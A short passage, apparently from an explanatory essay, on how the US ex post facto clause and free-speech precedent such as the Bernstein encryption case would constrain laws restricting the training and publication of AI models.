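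The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for something that was legal when they did it, so an engineer who trained a model in June could not go to prison for that training under a law passed in July. Congress could forbid the engineer to keep running or sharing the model, but it would have to do so explicitly and give people time to hand over or delete what they had.

Judges would have to decide whether a training method is more like Bernstein's program or a bomb design, and how much evidence of danger the government needs before it can keep someone from publishing. They are unlikely to settle either question until a case reaches them, and the government may again drop the case if the method leaks first.
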